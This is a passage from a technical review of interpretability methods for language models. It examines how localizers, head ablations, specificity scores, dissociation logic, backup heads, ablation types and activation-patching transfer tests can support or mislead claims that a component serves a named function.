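Localizers for more abstract abilities have been less successful. AlKhamissi's team borrowed two more from neuroscience, one contrasting hard and easy arithmetic and the other using the false-belief contrast described earlier, with ten stories of each kind. With each localizer, only three or four of the ten models had units that seemed specialized. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models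 and added the comparison with the least active units. Removing the top units did no more damage than removing random ones, and on a mathematics test, removing the least active units did the most damage. On three tests of reasoning about beliefs, removing the arithmetic units did more damage than removing the units identified with the belief stories.

The small number of stories may be part of the reason. With ten of each kind, the top 1% of a large model's units will include many that scored high by chance or responded to an incidental difference between the two sets. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding a second contrast, between 48 stories about pain and versions of those stories without it, and keeping only units that pass both tests. Neuroscientists have done something similar with human subjects. *On Emergent Social World Models* notes that economic games and stories about moral intent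 activate the same brain region as stories about false beliefs.

### Heads for retrieval, inference and decisions

*Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names attention heads after mental functions. The researchers had GPT-4o break 750 questions into steps and label each step with one of eight functions, including retrieval, knowledge recall, mathematical calculation, inference and decision-making. After human checking, 570 questions with 3,402 steps remained. The researchers then trained a probe to predict a step's function from the heads' activations, and scored each head by its influence on the probe's predictions. They called heads that scored high for retrieval "retrieval heads", and so on.

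The study compared each function with the other seven. This is better than comparing a task with random text, but the steps differ in more than their function. Calculation steps contain numbers and usually have a number as the answer. They probably come mostly from the two collections of mathematics problems among the five sources. A head that carries information about numbers would help the probe recognize calculation even if the head never calculates. The design lacks calculation in words, such as "half of a dozen", and steps full of numbers that require no calculation, such as finding a date in a paragraph.

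Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, used a similar method for models that process images as well as text. They trained a separate probe for each head and function, using equal numbers of steps that did and did not involve the function. They checked that the eight functions overlapped in their ranges of phrasing and length, so these two factors don't explain the probes' accuracy, though differences in subject matter or type of answer might. Fewer than 7% of heads had a probe accuracy above 90%.

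Those balanced sets make the probe look more reliable than it would be in use. If a probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of step, and the function is involved in one step in eight, then only 56% of the steps the probe assigns to the function will involve it. In both studies the probe also received the average activation of the head's whole layer. Some of the accuracy credited to a head may therefore come from other heads in its layer, although differences between heads in the same layer must come from the heads themselves. A control task like Hewitt and Liang's could help, by assigning a random label to each topic, such as trains or cooking, and testing whether probes on the same heads predict those labels equally well.

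Both teams then suppressed the heads they had named and compared the damage with that caused by suppressing random heads. As with the language units, this shows that the chosen heads matter but not that they match their names. A comparison with heads given a different name is more informative, and Ma and colleagues made one for retrieval (finding information in the prompt) and knowledge recall (supplying facts from memory). In the table, accuracy is the share of answers that stayed close to the model's original answer.

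| Heads suppressed in Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on retrieval | Accuracy on recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2% | 33.3% |
| Recall heads | 75.3% | 38.4% |

The recall heads fit their name fairly well, because suppressing them affected recall much more than retrieval. The retrieval heads don't, because suppressing them reduced accuracy on recall even more than suppressing the recall heads did. That would make sense if the retrieval heads perform an operation that both functions need. The evidence is mixed, though. On a second measure, the similarity of the new answers to the old ones, the recall heads mattered more for recall than the retrieval heads did. In another model, Qwen3 8B, suppressing the retrieval heads reduced accuracy on retrieval but not on recall.

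Jiang and colleagues made such comparisons for more functions and generally found the largest drop when the suppressed heads matched the function. But each study compares only functions from its own list of eight. Several of these functions could share an operation, such as finding the relevant earlier token, and a head that performs it would be named after whichever function its activations predicted best. Ma and colleagues concede that a head may support several functions or change with context, but their method assumes one function per head.

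## Removing a component and comparing the damage across tasks

If removing a component makes a model worse at a task, the component mattered for that task, but the damage doesn't show what the component was doing. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer and, in a near-identical version, the Atari console. The simulated chip started three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The study then damaged the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time by forcing each permanently on. A game counted as lost if the chip never drew the first frame.

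| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | about 1,565 |

By the usual reasoning, some of the 186 transistors would be "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because each transistor only helps carry out a simple function, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. Donkey Kong presumably needs some function before its first frame that the other two games happen not to need, but a fourth game might need it too. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more meaningful if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation.

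### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have been drawing conclusions from damage for much longer. In *Double Dissociation*, Davies (2010) cites Hans-Lukas Teuber's 1955 discussion of patients with damage to both temporal lobes who had trouble telling things apart by sight. Davies distinguishes whether other areas are also involved in the task (localization) from whether this area is also involved in other tasks (dedication). Researchers who name a component after a task are making a claim about dedication, usually with evidence that bears only on localization.

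If the patients can still tell things apart by touch, they show a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task and spares another. Teuber pointed out that the visual task might just be easier to disrupt. In Karl Lashley's experiments, destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex seriously disturbed its memory of a complex maze, while memory of a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as 50%. This difference doesn't show that rats have a brain area for complex mazes, because the damage had this effect wherever it was in the cortex.

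Teuber therefore asked for a double dissociation, in which damage somewhere else produces the reverse pattern. The psychologist Tim Shallice found a loophole in one common version of this test. Imagine a single system that performs two tasks. Performance on Task I withstands moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on Task II declines steadily. With invented numbers:

| | Task I | Task II |
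|---|---|---|
| Patient with mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| Patient with severe damage | 5% | 20% |

One patient does better on Task I than on Task II, and the other does the reverse, although both have damage to the same system. To rule out such cases, Shallice requires the first patient to do better than the second on Task I and worse on Task II. These two patients fail that test, because the one with mild damage does better on both tasks.

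The heads that Ma and colleagues named for retrieval and recall in Llama 3.1 8B also fail this test. Suppressing each group harmed its own function more than the other, but suppressing the retrieval heads harmed both functions more than suppressing the recall heads did. A single shared system, damaged to two different degrees, could therefore explain these results.

Nam and colleagues found a crossover on the task of turning singulars into plurals. A mask fitted to disable learning from examples left accuracy at 0% when the model was given examples and 21% when it was given an instruction. A mask fitted in the same way to disable following instructions left accuracy at 92% with examples and 0% with an instruction. Damaging a single system to two different degrees could not produce this pattern.

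Even a crossover can have other explanations, such as both tasks using the same two modules but depending on them to different degrees. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that David Plaut trained in 1995 to produce the meanings of words from their spellings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they benefited more from the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into it. Damage to those connections mostly impaired performance on concrete words, and damage to the feed-forward connections mostly impaired performance on abstract words, even though the network had no module for either kind of word.

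Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism. They attribute these to chance, arguing that performance after damage follows a bell curve and researchers notice the extreme cases. Researchers who study language models can check for this by removing many random sets of heads and counting how often a dissociation as strong appears. Davies replies to the skeptics that double dissociations are meant to support one theory over another, as other scientific evidence does, and not to prove a theory by themselves.

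### A score for causal specificity

Causal specificity is how much more the removal of a component harms one task than another. To calculate it, first measure the damage to a task $T$ from removing a component $C$:

$$\Delta_T(C) = \text{average of } \left[\log p(\text{correct answer}) - \log p(\text{correct answer without } C)\right]$$

Then subtract the damage to a control task from the damage to the target task:

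$$\text{specificity}(C) = \Delta_{\text{target}}(C) - \Delta_{\text{control}}(C)$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 0.1 nats means the probability of the correct answer falls by about 10%, and a loss of 0.69 nats means it halves. A score near zero can mean that the removal harmed both tasks equally or that it harmed neither, so both terms need reporting as well as the difference.

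### Five heads in GPT-2

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) used this score on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The target task was copying. The model saw four random words, a period and the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. The control task was adding two numbers between 1 and 20.

While checking some existing code, Huang found an error that is easy to make. Each layer of GPT-2 places the outputs of its twelve heads side by side in one long vector and multiplies that vector by a matrix:

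$$\text{output} = W_O\,[z_1, z_2, \ldots, z_{12}]$$

Removing head 3 requires setting $z_3$ to zero before the multiplication. The code instead set a head-sized slice of the final output to zero. Every number in that output mixes contributions from all twelve heads, so the code removed only a small part of each head's contribution. It ran without any visible problem, but its estimates of the heads' importance were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two methods' top-five lists had no heads in common.

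Accuracy was also a poor measure of damage, so Huang used the log-probability of the correct answer. GPT-2 got 0% of the additions right, so its accuracy there could not fall, but the log-probability still could. It got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, and when accuracy is that high, removing a head can make the correct answer much less probable without changing the model's output.

Huang removed the heads one at a time, picked the five whose removal did the most damage on 100 copying prompts, and measured those five again on another 100. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model and 1,000 from the same layers as the chosen five. Huang also ran the procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads. All figures are in nats, averaged over the heads in a set.

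| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to copying, chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Damage to copying, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Damage to copying, random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Specificity, chosen heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Specificity, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |

In GPT-2, removing one of the chosen heads lowered the probability of the right word by about a third, while removing a random head lowered it by 3%. No random set of heads did as much damage, so the chosen heads matter for copying.

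It is much less certain that the five heads matter especially for copying. Removing them also did about 0.27 nats of damage on addition (0.412 minus the specificity score of 0.139). That score is not unusual, since 90% of random sets of heads scored between −0.130 and 0.163 (p = 0.078). In the one larger run Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 prompts per task, the score fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The damage may have spread to addition because four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where a change can affect everything the later layers compute.

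In DistilGPT2, the score of 0.492 was far outside the range for random heads (p = 0.001). But DistilGPT2 got every addition wrong. Removing a head can't damage an ability the model doesn't have, so the low damage on addition doesn't show that these heads are unnecessary for addition. A better control would be a task that the model performs about as accurately as it copies.

### A procedure for comparing damage

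Huang's results suggest the following steps:

1. Remove each head before the output matrix mixes it with the others, and write a test that confirms nothing else has changed.
2. Measure the log-probability of the correct answer, on tasks that the model can do.
3. Choose the components on one set of prompts and measure the damage on another.
4. Compare the damage with that from many random sets of the same size, both from the whole model and from the same layers.
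5. Calculate specificity against several control tasks, and calculate it for the random sets too.

*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, uses a similar protocol. It removes heads at the correct point and tests them on new examples. It then takes the model's average score with random heads from the same layers removed and subtracts its score with the chosen heads removed. It also corrects its significance tests for the number of comparisons, which matters when there are several control tasks. But it uses only three random draws, which is enough to compute an average but too few to show how much random sets vary. Huang could use 1,000 because each draw only averaged results already measured for single heads.

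### Math heads, retrieval heads and the choice of control tasks

Recent studies seem to support opposite views of how models are organized. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Anna Bair and colleagues report that a few heads are necessary for a particular capability and hardly matter for others. Studies of retrieval heads, which find information in the prompt, report that removing the heads identified using one task harms performance on many others.

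Bair's team studied mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming in six models. They removed small random groups of heads, recorded the model's accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate how much each head contributed. Removing the top five math heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by 41 percentage points, while removing five random heads lowered it by 6. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the top five math heads lowered accuracy by 60 points. In each model, the average score fell by only about 1 point on four general benchmarks, which test choosing a plausible continuation, yes-or-no questions about a passage, science questions, and exam questions from many subjects.

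These results show that the heads matter for math and hardly matter for the four benchmarks, but they don't show that the heads are dedicated to math. The team's results by dataset don't include the effect of removing the math heads on coding, swearing or rhyming. Coding would be especially informative, because programs also combine values. Removing two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, causes most of the damage. Earlier work found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second, so they might be fetching the first and second of any two items. To test this, one could remove them and ask the model which of two words comes first in the alphabet.

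Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, built eight tasks that are much more alike, each of which involves finding a fact in a company's annual report. In three models, they ranked the heads separately for each task, then removed the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight. Within each model, accuracy fell broadly across the tasks. Restoring the heads' original outputs recovered much of the lost log-probability, while restoring those of random heads did not. This is good evidence that the eight tasks share heads, but because they all involve extracting facts, it doesn't show whether the heads are also needed for anything else.

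*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) used a control task less similar to the main one. Removing retrieval heads severely damaged the model's ability to find a sentence hidden in a long text, but had little effect on its ability to answer questions from its own knowledge. With the result on annual reports, this suggests that the model needs these heads to read from the prompt, whichever fact it has to find.

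Other studies have found the same heads at work in tasks with very different names:

- *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) identifies heads that connect a description with the matching part of an image. They also matter for counting, for judging spatial relations and for visual math.
- *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) identifies heads for reading text, tables and formulas in images. In one model, removing the top 20 formula heads lowered the share of words it retrieved correctly in an ordinary text task from 0.91 to 0.25. Removing retrieval heads in turn damaged the reading of images. The study concludes that both tasks use one broader operation of retrieving and copying.
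- *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that a single head in Gemma 4 31B was the most important one for both copying and binary addition. Someone who had tested only addition might have called it an addition head.

None of this contradicts the findings on math heads. A head that reads numbers from the prompt could be essential for math, useful for extracting figures from a report, and unnecessary for choosing a plausible continuation. Which of these a researcher discovers depends on the control task. For a suspected math head that may be fetching one of two items:

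| Control task | If there is little damage | If there is much damage |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks | Ordinary language use doesn't depend on the head | The head does something basic, or removing it breaks the model |
| Same suspected operation, different topic (which of two words comes first in the alphabet?) | The head is limited to math, or it performs some other operation | The head probably performs a general operation |
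| Same topic without the operation (what is the result of a multiplication called?) | Mathematical content alone doesn't require the head | The head handles mathematical content more broadly |
| Same format, different content | The format doesn't explain the damage to math | The head may be handling the format |

The last row is based on a mistake that Bair's team avoided. They used multiple-choice questions to look for heads behind hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced accuracy on these questions to about the level of guessing. Its removal left accuracy on three general benchmarks intact, but accuracy on a fourth, which consists of exam questions in a very similar format, also fell to the level of guessing. The team concluded that the head probably handles the format. If the first three benchmarks had been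 the only controls, it would have looked like a hazardous-knowledge head.

Damage across many tasks can also be misleading. The team found a few "universal heads" whose removal harms many tasks, mostly in the first two layers. Removing one of them, L1H29, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 81 points on math, 63 on coding and 38 on the general benchmarks. The model also repeated the same sentence over and over in its answers to word problems, and answered every request in one coding test with a function that checks for prime numbers. So the model may simply stop working properly without this head, in which case the damage doesn't show that the head performs a particular step in all these tasks.

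Removing L1H29 made almost no difference to swearing or rhyming, so it would have looked like a math head if those had been the only controls. Bair and colleagues excluded universal heads from their task-specific results. This makes sense for finding specialized heads, but the heads that remain look more specialized than the full set of heads that matter for math.

Some tasks are also more fragile than others, regardless of which heads the researcher removes. Anand and colleagues found that tasks that collapsed in one model tended to collapse in the others too. How badly each task was damaged in one model explained 18–59% of the variation in another, while how much damage each task's heads did explained only 2–15%. A component will therefore look general if the control task is fragile and specific if it is sturdy. Using several control tasks and calculating the same scores for random heads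 helps correct for this.

### Backup heads

Removing a component can also cause little damage even when the component does important work, because other components may take over. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small supply the missing name in sentences about two people at a store. When the researchers removed them, other heads that don't normally copy the name to the output began to do so. The researchers called these "backup name mover heads". *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar self-repair in language models.

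Backup heads cause two errors. The main heads look less important than they are, because the backups compensate for their loss. The backups look irrelevant, because removing them changes little while the main heads are working. To detect this, researchers can remove the two groups separately and together:

$$\text{interaction} = \Delta(A \text{ and } B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

Suppose removing the main heads raises the loss by 0.2 nats, removing the backups doesn't change it, and removing both raises it by 1.5 nats. The interaction is 1.3 nats, so most of each group's importance shows only when the other group is also removed. Bair and colleagues could easily miss such a pair, because their regression treats interactions as noise. To find the math heads in Llama 3.1 8B, they removed about 2% of the heads at a time in 100 random groups, so any particular pair of heads had only about a 4%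 chance of ever being removed together.

Backups also distort comparisons between tasks. Suppose a head contributes 1 nat each to copying and addition, but a backup can replace 0.8 nats of that in addition. The measured damage will be 1 nat for copying and 0.2 nats for addition, which gives a specificity of 0.8 for a head that contributes equally to both tasks.

Tasks seem to differ in how easily other heads can replace a removed one. When Nam and colleagues repeated their fitting procedure, almost no heads helped with syntax in every run. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 25% for math and 19% for commonsense questions, so heads are apparently much easier to replace for syntax. Removing a single head is therefore more likely to harm math than syntax, even if the model normally uses that head for both.

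### What to put in place of the removed component

The damage also depends on what replaces the component's output, since later layers always receive something. Researchers use several kinds of ablation.

| Kind of ablation | Replacement | What remains of the component's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Nothing |
| Mean | The average output over a set of reference prompts | Whatever is the same in all the reference prompts |
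| Resampling | The output from another prompt, repeated with many prompts | Whatever is the same in all the prompts used |
| Optimal | The constant output that harms the model least | A fixed contribution that doesn't depend on the prompt |

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an arbitrary value that the component may never produce in normal use. Later layers may rely on its usual output as a constant background. In that case, some of the damage comes from the unfamiliar zeros rather than from the loss of the component's computation. Huang used zero ablation and acknowledges this weakness.

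*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the reference prompts and keeps what the prompts share, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. In the original sentences about the store, one name always appears twice, so averaging over them would preserve the information that some name is repeated. *Interpretability in the Wild* instead averaged over sentences with three different names, which removed this information and kept the grammar.

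Suppose a head signals the output language to later layers. If every reference prompt asks for a translation into English, the head's average output still carries the signal for English, and mean ablation will make the head look unimportant. Using reference prompts that ask for translations into several languages would remove the signal. In a comparison across tasks, mean ablation can also overstate a head's importance. Replacing a dedicated translation head's output with its average over translation prompts may disrupt arithmetic merely because that average is out of place there, which would make the head look general.

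Resampling averages the effects of many replacements, whereas mean ablation averages the outputs first. Suppose a head outputs +1 for half of all prompts and −1 for the other half. Mean ablation replaces its output with 0, which the head never produces. Resampling uses +1 or −1 each time, which are values that later layers normally receive. *The Hydra Effect* describes resampling as probably the most principled of the three common methods, though it takes many samples to give a reliable result.

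*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) studies the last method in the table. This method uses the constant that does the least harm, so the remaining damage can't come from a badly chosen constant.

Zero ablation doesn't always exaggerate the damage. In image networks, Morcos and colleagues found it significantly less harmful than mean ablation. The choice made little difference for the five math heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on word problems fell by 41 points with zeros and 36 with averages, and scores on the general benchmarks fell by 1 point either way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which measures how task-specific groups of components are, repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. If a component appears specific to a task under one kind of ablation but not another, the specificity may come from the replacement value, and the researcher should not yet name the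 component after the task.

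## Testing whether the function carries over to other prompts and tasks

A transfer test uses activation patching to check whether copying a component's activation from one prompt to another also carries over its proposed function. Suppose someone thinks an attention head holds the instruction "add". They record the head's activation on "What time is it 2 hours after 5:00?" and insert it while the model processes "What time is it 2 hours before 5:00?" If they are right, the model should answer 7:00 instead of 3:00.

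Getting a model to answer a subtraction problem with the result of the matching addition is a stricter test than showing that ablation hurts the model's performance. Many interventions would make the model get the subtraction wrong, but few would make it give the answer to the addition.

### Two successful transfers

The best-known example comes from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They gave the model GPT-J lists of examples, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word to answer in the same way. To find the attention heads that carry the task, they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer followed a rule. They then replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its average output on intact lists and measured how much more likely the right answer became. They kept the ten heads with the largest average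 effect across many tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on intact lists for that task.

The team then added this vector to the residual stream while the model read a prompt with no examples. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of x, I usually", with a real word in place of x, GPT-J continued with the word's opposite 61% of the time, compared with 0% without the vector. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to produce this effect in Gemma 3 models.

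The same ten heads supply the vectors for antonyms, capital cities and French translation. Calling any of them an "antonym head" would therefore be wrong, even though their combined output on an antonym prompt carries the antonym task. A successful transfer shows what an activation contains, but not whether the component is dedicated to that content.

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, transferred a selection criterion from one prompt to another. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they took the query vectors of 79 heads at the end of a prompt to find the fruit in a list. They inserted these vectors into a prompt to find the vehicle in a different list. In 86% of cases, the model then ranked the fruit in the new list above every other item. The two lists had no items in common, so the heads can't have just carried over the first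 answer. The transfer still worked 80% of the time when the first list contained no fruit.

### Heads that pass every test but this one

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tried to transfer computations between prompts using heads that had already passed the more usual tests. The study covers Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and five families of computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or even), dates and clock times. It distinguishes four kinds of evidence:

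- **Necessity:** removing the head harms the task.
- **Readable information:** a simple probe can tell from the head's activation which computation the prompt calls for.
- **Repair in the same prompt:** after an ablation, restoring the head's original activation undoes the damage.
- **Transfer:** inserting the activation into another prompt changes which computation the model performs.

Quirke chose heads by a specificity score, the damage to one family minus the largest damage to any other. Probes on the top five heads identified the family with 76–93% accuracy, but random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well, so this is weak evidence about those particular heads.

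The clock-time prompts in Qwen provide the clearest example. Removing the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which cuts its probability to about 15% of what it was. The drop for any other prompt family was at most 0.486 nats. When Quirke tested the leading head, L0H0, separately, restoring its activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%. The head evidently matters while the model reads the question, which is when one would expect it to register "add" or "subtract".

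Inserting L0H0's activation from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, more than tripling its probability. This doesn't show that the patch transferred addition, because the increase was larger, 1.338 nats, when both prompts called for the same computation. Those prompts had no operation to switch, so the patch must have moved something else. It also made impossible answers and answers in the wrong format more likely. Patching all five heads together gave the same pattern, with increases of 1.328 nats when the computations differed and 1.600 when they matched.

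L0H0's position in the first layer may explain this. The head reads the tokens before any other layer has processed them, so its activation across a whole prompt probably carries much information about the prompt's words and numbers besides whether it contains "after" or "before".

### What each control excludes

The comparison that showed the problem is one of several matched controls. Each control changes the pair of prompts or the patch to rule out a different explanation for a rise in the source answer.

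| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | Patches between prompts that call for the same operation but differ in context or wording | The patch carries over the source prompt's general context |
| Same answer | Patches between prompts that call for different operations but have the same answer | The patch carries information about the answer |
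| Same prompt | Patches a prompt with its own activation | The patching procedure itself disturbs the model |
| Matched random | Inserts a random change of the same size | Any change of that size would have the effect |

For the example at the start of this section, a same-answer control could patch from "2 hours after 5:00" into "3 hours before 10:00", since both answers are 7:00. If the patch raises 7:00 as much there as in the main test, the head may be carrying the answer instead of the operation.

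Quirke also requires the patch to change which answer the model ranks first. Part of the activation of another Qwen head, L14H15, seemed to carry information about ordered choices such as "largest" and "smallest". Strengthening the patch steadily raised the source answer's log-probability, by up to 0.222 nats. But the patch didn't change which answer ranked first, even on prompts where the two answers were nearly tied, and the log-probability sometimes moved as much in same-answer controls.

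Heads in other models failed in two ways. In the table, "repair" is the share of ablation damage undone by restoring the head's activation in the prompt, and "effect" is the change in the source answer's log-probability.

| Model and family | Head | Repair | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
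| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 0.95 | +0.126, but controls moved about as much |

The first four heads are needed in their own prompt, but patching their activations into another prompt either has no effect or moves the answer the wrong way. The fifth resembles L0H0 because patching it has an effect that isn't specific to the computation.

L23H12 was the leading arithmetic head in Qwen, but a wider test showed that "arithmetic head" would have been the wrong name for it. Restoring it had helped only at the positions of the answer. When Quirke removed it on more prompts, right answers became wrong on 9.2% of arithmetic prompts and on up to 10% of control prompts, mostly clock times.

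### What a failed transfer can mean

A failed transfer is informative only if the method would have detected a transferable state. Quirke checked this with known function vectors. In Qwen, adding one raised the success rate on comparison prompts from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task unspecified. When the prompt asked for the opposite, the success rate stayed at zero. The method can therefore supply a missing instruction, but this check doesn't show that it can override one already in the prompt, which the patched heads had to do.

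A second check did involve overriding an instruction. Quirke trained a tiny transformer three times to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit of each result. In one run, the model formed a compact internal state for the operation. Changing that state made the model switch operations in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random change of the same size. The other two runs formed no such state, so Quirke couldn't test the method on them.

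Quirke had no example of attention heads overriding an explicit instruction in a full-sized model. Sen Sharma and colleagues provide one, since their second prompt asked for a vehicle. But they patched 79 heads at once and report that patching only one often had too little effect because the other heads counteracted it. They also selected heads that succeeded at transfer and then tested them on new prompts, whereas Quirke selected heads by how much damage removing them caused. Quirke's failures may therefore mean that the instruction is spread over more heads than the patches moved, or that blocks of neurons carry it.

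The tests also cover only 15 combinations of model and family, and only about 8 of those received the full transfer test. Each family had 25 prompts, and the head patches lack a full set of confidence intervals. The results are good evidence that necessity, readability and repair do not guarantee transfer, but they don't show that these models lack a transferable "add" state.

Quirke also looked for such a state outside the heads, using problems of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$ in Qwen. A direction in the residual stream distinguished plus from minus very well, but adding it produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials from plus to minus and 0 of 32 from minus to plus. The true rate for each switch is therefore below about 11% with 95% confidence. For one of the two switches, the intervention barely affected the output at all, so that result is weaker evidence.

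### One circuit for two tasks

A head that performs a general operation should also perform it in tasks that don't look alike. Quirke found no overlap between the top five heads for different families, but the selection score makes overlap unlikely, because a head that matters for several families gets a low score.

Bair and colleagues found that two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, accounted for most of the damage to Llama 3.1 8B's performance on word problems. Quirke's procedure selected heads with the same numbers in the older Llama 3 8B, with L16H21 as the leading head for clock times and L15H13 as one of five for dates. It selected 25 of the model's 1,024 heads in total, and a random selection of that size would include both less than 1 time in 1,000. The numbers refer to the same heads only if the newer model inherited its weights from the older one. If it did, the two studies named the same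 heads after different tasks.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) made an early attempt to test reuse directly in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared the task that uses the sentences about two people at a store with one about colored objects. A prompt in the second task might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's color. In both tasks, the model must choose among several candidates in the text and copy one.

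In GPT-2 Medium, the two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important attention heads (78%). The heads that detect repetition and the heads that copy the answer did similar work in both. The tasks differed mainly in how the model chose what to copy. In the color task, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the candidates and didn't help, so other heads directed the copying heads to the right object.

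GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the color questions right. Merullo and colleagues predicted that the inhibition heads would help if they had the right input, so they forced three of them to attend to the two wrong colors, along with another head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. When they adjusted only the three inhibition heads, accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the copying heads attended less to the wrong colors, as expected from the circuit for names. These results are good evidence that the inhibition heads suppress candidates of more than one kind, and that "S-inhibition", which refers to the subject of a sentence, is too narrow a name. The intervention isn't a practical fix, because the researchers had to know which colors were wrong.

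The 78% overlap is weaker evidence than the repair. Merullo and colleagues' method doesn't automatically produce a high overlap. When they checked two less similar tasks, choosing a later year shared only 17–22% of its components with the other circuits, and recalling capital cities shared 25%. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* finds heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, using a different method that also counts whole blocks of neurons. In one model, all six tasks in the study shared 17 components, and 14 of these were such blocks. A block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can both depend on it while using different neurons. When the study compared single neurons, the overlap almost vanished except between two closely related sets of questions.

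Low overlap is equally hard to interpret. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each of two tasks in larger versions of GPT-2. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several heads in the XL model still did the same kind of work in both tasks. A bigger model may have many heads that can perform the same operation and use different ones for different tasks.

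### Moving the intervention instead of the activation

Researchers can also choose heads using one task, remove them during another, and check whether the removal has the same effect. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, did this with a common kind of distraction. A model that has just read that the capital of Japan is Tokyo becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo" when completing a sentence about the capital of China. Removing certain heads reduces this distraction. Earlier researchers had concluded that these heads were largely specific to one type of relation, such as the one between countries and their capitals.

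Zheng and Shi searched for such heads in Llama 3.1 8B with 19 relations, including animals and their categories, objects and their colors, and parts and wholes. They selected one set of 80 heads for each relation and another set of 80 using a mixture of relations. They then removed each set and measured how much this restored of the preference for the right answer that the distracting sentence had taken away. A score of 1 means that removal restored all of it, and a higher score means that removal did more than cancel the distraction. The mixed set scored 1.46 on average and the relation-specific sets scored 1.40, so one search on many relations worked at least as well as a separate search for each. Removing the mixed set also did less harm to completions without a distracting sentence.

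The narrow searches had mostly found shared heads. Of the 80 heads in the mixed set, 75 also appeared in at least one relation-specific set, though 19 random sets of 80 heads would be expected to include about 63 of them. The average overlap is stronger evidence, since a relation-specific set shared about 33 heads with the mixed set, compared with 6 expected by chance. Heads that the narrow searches rarely selected had almost no effect (0.08).

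A set of heads still worked best on the relation used to find it, and slightly better on similar relations than on unrelated ones. But most of the effect comes from heads that someone who had studied only capitals could have misnamed "capital-confusion heads".

### The same facts with a different task

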